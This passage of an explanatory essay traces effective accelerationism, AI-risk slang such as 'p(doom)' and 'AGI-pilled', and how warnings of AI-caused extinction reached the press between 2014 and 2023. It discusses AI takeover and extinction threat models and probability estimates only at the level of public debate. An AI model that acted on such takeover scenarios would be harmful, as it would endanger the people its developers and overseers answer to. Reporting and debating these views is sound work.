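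The physics supports much less than this. The Crooks theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and does not rank a fast-growing civilisation above a slow one. Classical thermodynamics gives the direction in which a process tends to run but not its speed, which is what accelerationists care about. Fisher's theorem describes a population in which some members can fail while the rest carry on, but humanity has only one civilisation to experiment with. In the conversation with Andreessen, Verdon accepted that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but thought the upside was worth it. People who fear superintelligence reply that part of that downside is permanent. This is a key disagreement between the two camps, and theorems about fitness can't settle it.

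The *Notes* also leaves a moral gap, because what nature tends towards need not be good, and helping it along needs a separate reason. A reader who commented below the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but the patient's family would still want the treatment.

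One reply from accelerationists is that nobody has a choice. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes a manifesto in which the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and "going back is not an option". Verdon told Fridman much the same about slowing down. But if growth is inevitable, it doesn't need a movement. Verdon answers that physics makes a better future likely and belief makes it more likely, because pessimists stop building and so bring about the decline they expect. This is coherent and may be true of morale in a company, but it gives up the claim that growth is inevitable, since people whose beliefs can speed up growth can presumably decide to slow it down.

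Verdon's other reply is that people cooperate more when there is more to share, and fight over what is left when there isn't. This argument doesn't rely on physics, and many people unfamiliar with Jeremy England's work would agree with it.

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, offers another defence of Verdon, which is that he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and so does not want AI to kill everyone. On this reading, he values consciousness rather than entropy. The *Notes* do say that unconscious forms of higher intelligence would lose out to conscious ones, so there is "no need to worry" about them, but they give little support for this prediction. The same commenter thinks the real divide is over whether markets will keep AI aligned with human interests. That seems right, because without the references to entropy, the *Notes*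 would still be a recognisable argument for free markets and fast growth, which is roughly the version that became popular.

### From a Twitter Space to a manifesto

Andreessen already held most of the views of effective accelerationism when he joined its founders for a Twitter Space in early 2023. He said that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, that politics without growth turns into a fight over fixed resources, and that society should "slam the throttle forward". He asked whether this made him a full effective accelerationist, and Verdon said it did.

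Bayeslord gave that audience the best available explanation of why e/acc had caught on. He said that many people already held these beliefs but lacked a word for them. The founders were busy and did not want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals", so they published a few principles and left readers to work out the rest. This vagueness gave critics little to attack, but it also left newcomers unsure what the movement wanted. Asparouhova writes that e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than about what it supported, and that Bayeslord had to tell people, with some irritation, that he supported alignment work and objected to fear and concentrated power.

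Some listeners were already uneasy. In a Space that March, the musician Grimes told the founders "You are freaking people out" and warned that they might provoke the regulation they opposed.

Support came from investors and company founders. According to The New Atlantis, those who had shown an interest by early 2024 included Andreessen; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator; Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion; and Jim O'Neill, an investor in science who had served in government. Some of these supporters added "e/acc" to their profile names to show solidarity.

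On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published a much longer statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) reported the same day that it ran to 5,200 words in fifteen parts, with line breaks like a poem. The manifesto argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because population and natural resources cannot keep growing for ever. Andreessen wants people in rich countries to use a thousand times as much energy, and everyone else to catch up. He thinks the world could hold 50 billion people or more, and that humanity should then settle other planets. He lists central planning, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle among his enemies, and says "existential risk" is one of several names for a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society.

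In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen argues for deliberately speeding up technological development. He calls this belief "accelerationism" rather than "effective accelerationism", and takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land. In place of footnotes, he lists "patron saints", starting with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and later including Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

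Andreessen and the founders disagree about the place of humans in the future, though neither side has emphasized it. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. The *Notes* welcome a future with minds that are no longer human, and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

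Two of Andreessen's arguments matter most for AI. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and the other 98% goes to society. That is a good reason to welcome useful inventions in general, but an average over past inventions is little help in judging one that might do great harm to people who neither bought nor sold it. He also writes that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". If AI does cure diseases, people will die because of delays. But Andreessen leaves out the people who might die because AI was developed too hastily, and a fair count would include both groups.

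The manifesto drew hostility as well as attention. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published the day after the manifesto, Meyer (2023) disputed Andreessen's claim that it was neither. The charge that it is political is easy to support, since it lists socialism and "statism" as enemies. Mother Jones objected that child mortality, homelessness and similar problems already have proven solutions that voters and donors decline to fund, and that, judging by history, the gains from technology would be unlikely to reach everyone. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects technology alone to fix these problems, though it doesn't show that new technology is useless.

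### A crisis and an unmasking

People outside Silicon Valley had begun to hear of effective altruism when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back within days. The technology critic Molly White writes in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, that the phrase "effective accelerationism" started to enter the mainstream with this crisis. White thinks both movements give the industry's usual impulses a thin philosophical justification. The accelerationists had not caused the crisis, but their name was available to journalists who described it as a clash over safety and needed a term for the other side.

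Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos on 1 December in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). Baker-White matched details that Jezos had let slip with public facts about Verdon, and had a forensic specialist compare recordings of the two voices. Verdon then confirmed it. The account had about 50,000 followers. Tan called Jezos "brother", Altman had joked with him on Twitter, and Elon Musk had praised his memes. Describing his method, Verdon told Forbes that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to "engineer it to be viral".

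Verdon thought Forbes was wrong to reveal his identity. He told Fridman that reporters had contacted his investors, and that he had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record. Forbes had already argued that his growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest. The article did little harm to his efforts to publicise e/acc. Later that month he appeared on Fridman's podcast, immediately after an interview with Jeff Bezos. The next day Fortune published *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023), with the opinion of "Beff Jezos" in its headline. The investor Joe Lonsdale also hosted him on his podcast, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, and presented e/acc as a counterforce to "doomer" movements. By February 2024, Verdon said, strangers in San Francisco were recognising him in the street.

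### Why it travelled faster than the fear

The people who worried about superintelligence took some thirty years to get from a mailing list to the front pages. The accelerationists were faster, partly through luck. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the first e/acc posts, and the open letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023, so millions of people were suddenly interested in an argument that e/acc's founders had already been having. The accelerationists also relied on their opponents' publicity. Their name, "effective accelerationism", is a pun on "effective altruism", which people in technology recognized because the other side had spent a decade promoting it to them.

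Joining e/acc also took less effort than joining the LessWrong community. A newcomer there faced hundreds of posts, and then perhaps a fellowship and a change of career. Someone who liked e/acc could read the *Notes* in ten minutes and add the label to their profile, so the label is a weak sign of conviction. Verdon himself gave up more: he left Google, sold his car, moved in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of computer chips, though this was partly an investment, since he was also starting a company that makes hardware for AI.

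Both movements had rich supporters, but at different stages. Yudkowsky was hoping for a millionaire donor in 1999, but large donations arrived only many years later, when there were institutions to fund. The accelerationists had Andreessen's attention within a year, before they had any institutions. He and Tan at first gave them an audience. Investors later put money into super PACs, which can spend without limit on American elections, rather than into a community of scholars.

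Bayeslord's remark that the beliefs were "already there" fits this history better than the idea that e/acc converted large numbers of people. Andreessen had been complaining about stagnation and praising builders long before he met Beff Jezos. E/acc probably changed what he called himself, and perhaps how freely he spoke, more than what he thought. It is hard to be sure whether the same is true of ordinary followers. Effective altruists have surveyed themselves for years, but the best figure Asparouhova could find for e/acc was an informal Twitter poll, in which respondents split about evenly between left and right.

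### Accelerationists in 2026

That even split may not have lasted. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) describes e/acc as popular with Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, and as favouring deregulation, above all of AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. Some people in these circles are close to government. Peter Thiel and others on the new right supported J. D. Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, and Vance became vice-president in 2025. O'Neill, one of the movement's early sympathisers, became deputy health secretary the same year. These personal links don't show that e/acc shaped policy, because an official can want light regulation due to competition with China, or a general dislike of rules, without having read e/acc's arguments about entropy.

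In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and fellow AI company leaders Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. This put accelerationists in an awkward position. In November Amodei proposed a law under which the government could block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect them from competitors. Three years earlier, Verdon had suggested on Fridman's podcast that "doomerism" served the same purpose. Sacks need not have taken the argument from e/acc, since economists have worried about regulatory capture for decades, but his use of it shows how easily people can make the movement's main political argument without mentioning the movement.

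Online friendships are weak evidence of shared beliefs, as Musk's case shows. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, was praising Jezos's memes by the end of that year, and supported a slowdown in 2026. He may have praised the memes simply because he found them funny.

The name "effective accelerationism" is still in use, though often by critics. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, from May 2025, attacks Verdon and Andreessen for presenting technology as inevitable and human dignity as secondary. In his 2026 interviews, Andreessen still argued for speed, using the older arguments about growth and human capability.

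At least one writer has argued that slowing AI down can serve accelerationist goals. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a soldiers' saying about how people who hurry make mistakes and lose time. Someone who wants the most progress over thirty years could reasonably accept a delay now if a disaster would otherwise lead governments to shut the whole industry down. This position would be harder to reconcile with the *Notes*, because somebody has to set the pace, and Jezos and Bayeslord did not trust anybody to do it.

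## What do phrases such as "p(doom)" and "AGI-pilled" tell a listener?

People who add "e/acc" to their profile name are openly declaring a side. Most of the vocabulary of the AI debate identifies its users less openly. Someone who asks a stranger "What's your p(doom)?" wants a number, but the question also hints at what the asker reads and whom they spend time with. Such an expression is called a marker phrase, or shibboleth, because using it shows that the speaker belongs to a group or shares its belief. "Shibboleth" is a Hebrew word that soldiers in the Book of Judges made people pronounce at a river crossing to catch their enemies.

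### Where six phrases came from

P(doom) is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The earliest known use seems to be a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Many people now hear the term as a sign of alarm, but Tyler thought the people who were alarmed were biased. He argued in another thread that the people with the highest estimates of p(doom) would be the ones to found organisations that warn of it. These organisations would promote high estimates because donors would give more when the danger looked greater, so anyone who wanted an accurate figure should look elsewhere.

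The term "p(doom)" stayed an inside joke until 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. That July, ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023) told Australians that AI experts had been asking each other for their p(doom). The New York Times wrote about the term in December, and a day later Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it as slang, alongside "rizz", Oxford's word of the year. By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described it as a term that AI's critics and optimists share. It reached the general public in September 2026. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained the term to people who had never heard of it.

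Business Insider also told readers that a high p(doom) makes you a "doomer". People were already using that word in the 2000s for those who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down civilisation. Applied to AI, it is mostly an insult. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls Yudkowsky one of the most prominent doomers and describes him as a combative autodidact who writes Harry Potter fan fiction. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which some people would consider a doomer's number. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant, among other things, the belief that doom is inevitable. The word can therefore refer to a high estimate or to a fatalistic attitude, and plenty of people have one without the other.

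Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists". The word rhymes with "incel", internet slang for a resentful man without a partner, and its users mean it as an insult. Its first use is hard to date, but in this sense it is probably no older than e/acc, which would put it in 2022 or later. "Decel" covers more people than "doomer" because it describes what someone wants rather than what they expect. For example, an illustrator who wants AI to slow down to protect copyright is a decel, even if she has never thought about extinction.

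Before leaving OpenAI in 2024, its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led his colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes the chants as taking place around the office, while MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, part of a series on conspiracy theories, places them at team meetings. In 2023 he also told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and assured them that going into it would be optional, according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao cited in Fortune (2025).

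Sutskever was at the centre of the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman that November. Elon Musk suggested on Twitter that something had frightened Sutskever into turning against Altman, and asked what it was. The question "What did Ilya see?" went viral soon afterwards, according to Manning's book chapter of the same name. People who repeat it usually hint at a frightening discovery in the laboratory. Later reporting suggests that Sutskever had instead come to distrust Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an article in The Atlantic, in which Sutskever tells three board members that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming with it. According to the headline of The Information's *What Ilya Saw*, Sutskever saw screenshots about Altman. They came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology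 officer. Sutskever's distrust might still have had something to do with safety, but it is not what most people have in mind when they ask the question.

"AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything, whether for good or ill. The term fits both Soares and Andreessen, and it is the only one of the six phrases that describes the belief the risk and acceleration camps share. The "-pilled" ending alludes to *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which the hero swallows a red pill and sees the world as it really is. In the film, people who haven't taken the pill are living in an illusion, so the term also implies that people who aren't convinced about AGI fail to see the world as it is. Internet users came to use "-pilled" for any kind of conversion, which makes the first use of "AGI-pilled" hard to date.

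### What people use them for

A phrase like "p(doom)" is shorthand for an argument. A person who gives a high probability has usually accepted that AI will surpass people, that nobody will be able to control it and that the result will be catastrophic. A listener who knows those steps can go straight to asking which one the speaker is surest of. This saves time as long as both people have the same steps in mind.

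Listeners often can't tell what a speaker means by "feeling the AGI". When a LessWrong user asked for a definition, in *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI”*, one reply said that people who feel the AGI picture trillions of brilliant autonomous agents covering the Earth with robot factories, rather than a better chatbot and some lost call-centre jobs. Another user thought it meant remembering, without a prompt, that AI will probably transform the world when making plans for the next 20 years. A third said it meant getting caught up in an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because these seem to outweigh their own information. Someone who had thought carefully about timelines and also felt the AGI objected to this. Under the first definition, economists who expect AGI to add less than 50 percentage points to economic growth don't feel it, so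 people who disagree with a forecast count as people who haven't understood it.

Using these phrases also suggests that the speaker belongs to the community. In the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) writes that people worried about AI celebrate when someone in power uses the term. He half remembers a Twitter joke that effective altruists with too low a p(doom) could no longer join the "cuddle pile". This signal is easy to fake because new arrivals learn the phrases faster than the arguments.

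The third use is to make a view easier to say aloud. Someone who would feel foolish announcing at dinner that everyone may soon die can give their p(doom) as "about 10%" and sound as if they are making a technical estimate. "What's your p(doom)?" is half a joke, so the person asking can always claim not to be serious. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". The head of an AI company would find it hard to say the second part in a press release. "What did Ilya see?" is safer still, because the person asking never has to claim that Sutskever saw anything.

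### What happens when outsiders pick up a phrase

How much a listener can learn about a speaker from a phrase depends on how many outsiders also use it. As an invented example, suppose an audience of 10,000 people contains 200 insiders, or 2%. Half of the insiders use a certain phrase, and so do 0.5% of everyone else, which makes 100 insiders and 49 outsiders. If a listener hears the phrase and knows nothing else about the speaker, the probability that the speaker is an insider is 100/149, or about 67%.

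Newspapers then explain the phrase to their readers, and outsiders' use of it rises to 5%. There are now 490 outsiders who use it and still only 100 insiders. By Bayes' theorem,

P(insider | phrase) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

In the same audience, the number of people using the phrase has almost quadrupled, from 149 to 590, although nobody has joined the community. Only 17% of the people who use it are now insiders.

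Insiders who want to recognise each other now have a reason to find a fresher phrase. If enough of them switch, using the old one can become evidence that the speaker is an outsider. For example, if insiders' use falls to 1% while outsiders' use stays at 5%, only 2 of the 492 people who say it would be insiders, or 0.4%, which is well below their share of the audience. But in a room where half the people are insiders, and half of those insiders still use the phrase, someone who says it has a 91% chance of being an insider, even after newspapers have explained it. We should therefore expect people to drop a popular phrase in public well before they drop it among friends.

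### The laboratories and "AGI"

"AGI" is a good test of this prediction because few insider terms have spread so widely. It began among a small group of researchers and futurists. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said at a press conference with President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon". If insiders abandon words that everyone else has learned, the laboratories should have been moving away from "AGI" in 2025.

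In *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun reports that Anthropic's Amodei avoids "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". The theory seems to fit his choice of words but not his reasons for it. In the worked example, insiders drop a phrase because it no longer marks them as believers, whereas Amodei objects to "AGI" because it still does. He finds it too "religious" and too "sci-fi". A company that sells software to banks may not want to sound religious to its customers.

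OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the term AGI but changed its definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion in profits. At the time, Microsoft would have lost its right to use OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached, so a lot of money depended on the definition. A 2024 DeepMind paper sorted AI into levels and placed what most people mean by AGI just one level above the systems that existed then. Sun thinks one of Altman's later definitions is especially weak. It describes AGI as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields.

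The retreat of 2025 was therefore mostly from strict meanings of "AGI" and much less from the word itself. Sun calls it "most insiders' term of choice", and in January 2026 Demis Hassabis was still estimating when AGI would arrive. Contracts, customers and investors explain the changes at least as well as a wish to stay ahead of the crowd. That wish may explain more on a smaller scale. When Sun wanted to meet true believers, she asked her friends for the "most AGI-pilled person you know". Talking about AGI was evidently no longer enough to identify them, so she needed a newer phrase.

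Sun concludes from the shifting definitions that faith, field-building and "ingroup signaling" explain "AGI" better than any technical milestone does, and she calls the term a shibboleth. When she asked a friend what AGI was, he said that we would know it when we saw it. An engineer told her she might as well ask when aliens would land. Neither could define AGI, though people around them were devoting their careers to it. The term's history supports her on field-building. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise it in 2002, wanted a title for his book and a name that would bring a scattered community together. His AGI had to have some understanding of itself. Later definitions dropped that requirement and were based instead on how many jobs a machine could do.

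A word can signal membership in a group and still refer to something real. "Bald" has no exact cutoff, but some men are bald. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't AGI on any of these definitions, and a machine that could do every job a person can would satisfy nearly all of them. People disagree about the cases in between. Sun accepts much of this. She expects powerful AI to arrive in fits and starts, as electricity did, and plans to keep saying "building AGI" because it is a useful shorthand. A commenter on her essay suggested that some people use the word to mean where the technology will end up, while others define it by the human ability that current systems most obviously lack, so their definition changes whenever the systems improve.

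Alex Hanna, who works at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender go further than Sun, arguing that "AGI" refers to no particular imminent technology. They think the term's vagueness helps executives collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They advise readers who hear the term to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide. That is a fair question to put to a company asking for subsidies, but it can't settle whether the technology is coming, because executives could profit from a vague word either way. On that point, Hanna and Bender rely on a separate claim, that chatbots are good at predicting words but that this doesn't equip them for the important work their makers promise. Readers have to judge that claim on technical evidence.

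### The dispute over p(doom)

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, asks people to stop using "p(doom)". The user who posted it had vaguely assumed that he coined the term. Yudkowsky complains that he spent two decades telling people not to swap made-up AI timelines at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they began to swap p(doom)s as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He also objects that the risk depends on what people do about it, that two people with the same number may have entirely different reasons for it, and that most people have no training in expressing such beliefs as probabilities.

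His first objection concerns one of several details that the number leaves out. A listener needs to know which disaster the speaker means, by when, and under what conditions.

| Speaker | Number | Which disaster | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Paul Christiano, AI researcher, 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI | Somebody builds it |
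| Paul Christiano, 2023 | About 20% | Human extinction | Not stated | Somebody builds powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None stated |
| Lex Fridman, podcaster, 2025 | About 10% | AI destroys humanity | Apparently at any time in the future | None stated |
| An investment strategist on CNBC | 50% | AI destroys humanity | By mid-century | None stated |

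Christiano is in the table twice because he gave different answers to different questions, and he has written that he generally doesn't know what other people mean by the term. A journalist can choose whichever of his figures makes the better headline. The scale can also be unclear. Business Insider explained p(doom) as a score out of 100, and its writer then gave a personal estimate of "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on a scale of 100, but one in 20 on the scale from 0 to 1 that The Spectator uses.

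Such confusion can make people think they disagree when they don't. A commenter on King's post imagines two people who both think AI will very probably take power away from humans, and who are not especially worried that it will kill them. One says 90% because they count the loss of power as doom, while the other says 5% because they count only extinction, and the first then believes that they disagree about the future. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus separates p(doom) from p(catastrophe), meaning serious harm short of extinction, and finds that few of his colleagues want to discuss either. In one of Tyler's early threads on LessWrong, somebody had already warned that comparing estimates of "p(success)" was pointless unless everyone meant the same thing by success.

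Defenders of p(doom) reply that words are worse. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, notes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another, so two people can use the same phrase and disagree widely. Numbers also let people catch contradictions. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does, is committed to a risk of at least 20%. If they then give a p(doom) of 5%, a friend can point out the inconsistency. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever estimating it, and wanted only a more exact question. Yudkowsky proposed asking people instead for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Others found this no clearer, and wanted to know whose policy he meant and how certain the prevention had to be.

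The Cosmos Institute essay makes the more basic objection that these probabilities can't be shown to be wrong. John Graunt, a London merchant, worked out in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six, and anybody could check his sums against the parish records, but there are no such records for extinction. Forecasters who predict elections well do so on questions that resolve quickly and resemble earlier ones, so their skill may not carry over. The essay compares AI researchers, whose estimates run from 0% to above 99%, to cardiologists who look at the same scans and disagree wildly about the patient. The comparison is a little unfair, because cardiologists agree on what heart failure is, while part of the spread in p(doom) comes from people answering different questions.

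If two people name a date, the outcome can help show whether 95% or 50% was the better estimate, although Cosmos Institute's essay also maintains that no outcome could settle this. Suppose the date is ten years away and humanity survives. One person gave survival a 5% chance and the other gave it 50%, so the outcome favours the second by ten to one. The essay's claim is more plausible for lower estimates, because survival would barely distinguish an estimate of 10% from one of 1%, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to compare them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

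In his post, King argues that explicit probabilities seem odd to most people, and that when someone uses one to support a claim that also seems odd, listeners reject both. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change kept their probabilities mostly in academic papers and told the public in ordinary language that the danger was serious. He would do the same with AI, and would first get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. He adds that "p(doom)" has become a tribal badge, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss its users as a group. A commenter answered that the belief itself is a far stronger badge. King replied that people often react to phrases more than to ideas, and will listen to talk of "embryo selection" that they would reject if it were called eugenics.

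King calls his argument "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal, though The Spectator did call the question "pseudo-scientific". Sun spent her first two years in San Francisco trying to shut out talk of the singularity, and found mantras such as "Feel the AGI" immature. Her friends' changes of mind and daily use of language models later persuaded her to take the subject seriously, so the vocabulary at most delayed her interest.

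The reaction to Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 was a rough test of King's prediction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect", in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders compared the estimate with the risks they accept in ordinary life, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of disaster. Many of them took the number more literally than some researchers do, rather than dismissing it as meaningless. Others decided that Hubinger had either blundered or was advertising the power of Anthropic's products a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

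## How did these ideas reach the press, and how much of its AI coverage do they fill?

Newspapers were reporting that AI might destroy humanity nearly a decade before they explained the term "p(doom)". Much of the argument came from the circles around LessWrong and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but editors seldom took it directly from them. They usually waited until someone their readers knew, or someone whose job gave their opinion weight, repeated it briefly enough to print.

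### A film, a physicist and a demon

In May 2014, four researchers wrote about superintelligence in the British newspaper The Independent, prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. They were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the only one known for his work on AI. The headline of their article, *Stephen Hawking*, named only the most famous of them. They warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last.

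In the same article, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) complained that little serious research on the danger was being done outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four, including Yudkowsky's MIRI, Bostrom's institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). When the University of Cambridge (2014) publicised the article, it introduced Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. A national newspaper had thus printed the argument and named the organisations that developed it, but readers met it as the opinion of Hawking, who was famous for his work on black holes.

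Elon Musk was more quotable that October, when he guessed in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said that "we're summoning the demon". CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him further as saying he was increasingly inclined to want regulators to oversee AI, perhaps internationally. Musk had joined CSER's advisory board some months earlier.

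Elon Musk likened artificial intelligence to "summoning the demon" on a Friday, and by Monday Fortune had reprinted a Time story about it, Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), which relied on a report in the Washington Post. The remark alone was enough for all three publications to run a story. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* openly explained why Musk's views drew attention. It compared him to the inventor who becomes Iron Man, and said that when such a pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens". It also traced his worry to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he had recommended on Twitter in August, when he called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

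The Monitor found an opponent, the investor Roger McNamee, who thought superintelligence was irrelevant beside mass surveillance, wasteful military spending and pollution. He believed these might ruin the planet before anybody got AI to work, but he did not argue that a superintelligence would be safe. Critics of the extinction argument still make a similar objection, though they now usually point to harms done by AI itself.

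Hawking gave his best-known warning in December, when an interviewer asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which relied on a basic form of AI. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his reply that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster than evolution could improve people. Good had described the same process as an intelligence explosion. For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had built a chatbot called Cleverbot. Carpenter expected AI to be a force for good, but added that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. The article then cited Musk's remark as evidence that others shared Hawking's concern.

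Hawking and Musk had no AI research of their own to report, so the coverage is evidence of their fame and of the reach of Bostrom's book. The coverage was also a small part of the news. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found very few articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between 2010 and 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019 and fell before ChatGPT was released.

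### Ten weeks in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, news sites published many more stories about AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before the release to 842 in the six months after it. Editors now wanted the warnings about AI that some people had spent years preparing, and four of the resulting stories appeared within ten weeks.

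The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Reporters could cover the letter without deciding whether superintelligence was possible. Its famous signatories included Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its demand for a six-month pause was easy to understand, and the dispute it started among researchers gave reporters a follow-up story.

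The 30,000 signatures that followed are harder to interpret. Anybody could sign online, and in the first days the organisers had to remove signatures entered in other people's names, including Yann LeCun's. The letter also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, so people could sign it without worrying about extinction.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. On 29 March Time published his alternative, an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed. Yudkowsky, who had no degree and had been making much the same case online for about two decades, was an exception among the people who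 brought these warnings to the press that spring. The letter probably made his view newsworthy, because a thousand respectable people had now called for a pause and he thought even that was too timid.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, which the New York Times reported on 1 May, had elements of a news story that the forum posts lacked. Hinton had won the Turing Award for helping to invent the methods behind the new systems. He was leaving a well-paid job so that he could speak freely, and he told the paper that part of him regretted his life's work. He used to think that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His reasons for alarm were similar to Bostrom's, but his resignation was an event that newspapers could report on the day, and an inventor turning against his invention is a familiar kind of story.

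The reporter, Cade Metz, had unusual influence over what Americans read about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier count in which he wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI from four American and British outlets over 11 years. They also cite research that found the ten most quoted AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts in American and British coverage. When so few people write the articles and are quoted in them, one scientist's change of mind can quickly alter the coverage.

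Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the last of the four on 30 May. Its single sentence of 22 words said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by then, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers had kept it short so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign it. The short length also suited editors, who could print the whole statement in the first paragraph of an article.

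The sentence achieved this by leaving out nearly everything people disagree about. It gave no date, no probability and no account of how AI would kill anyone, and it proposed no policy. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it honestly. The signatures show that several hundred well-informed people were willing to say in public that extinction was worth taking seriously, which few of them had done before. We can't tell from the statement how many had recently come to believe this and how many had believed it for years but hadn't wanted to say so alone.

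### A scenario, a bestseller and a documentary

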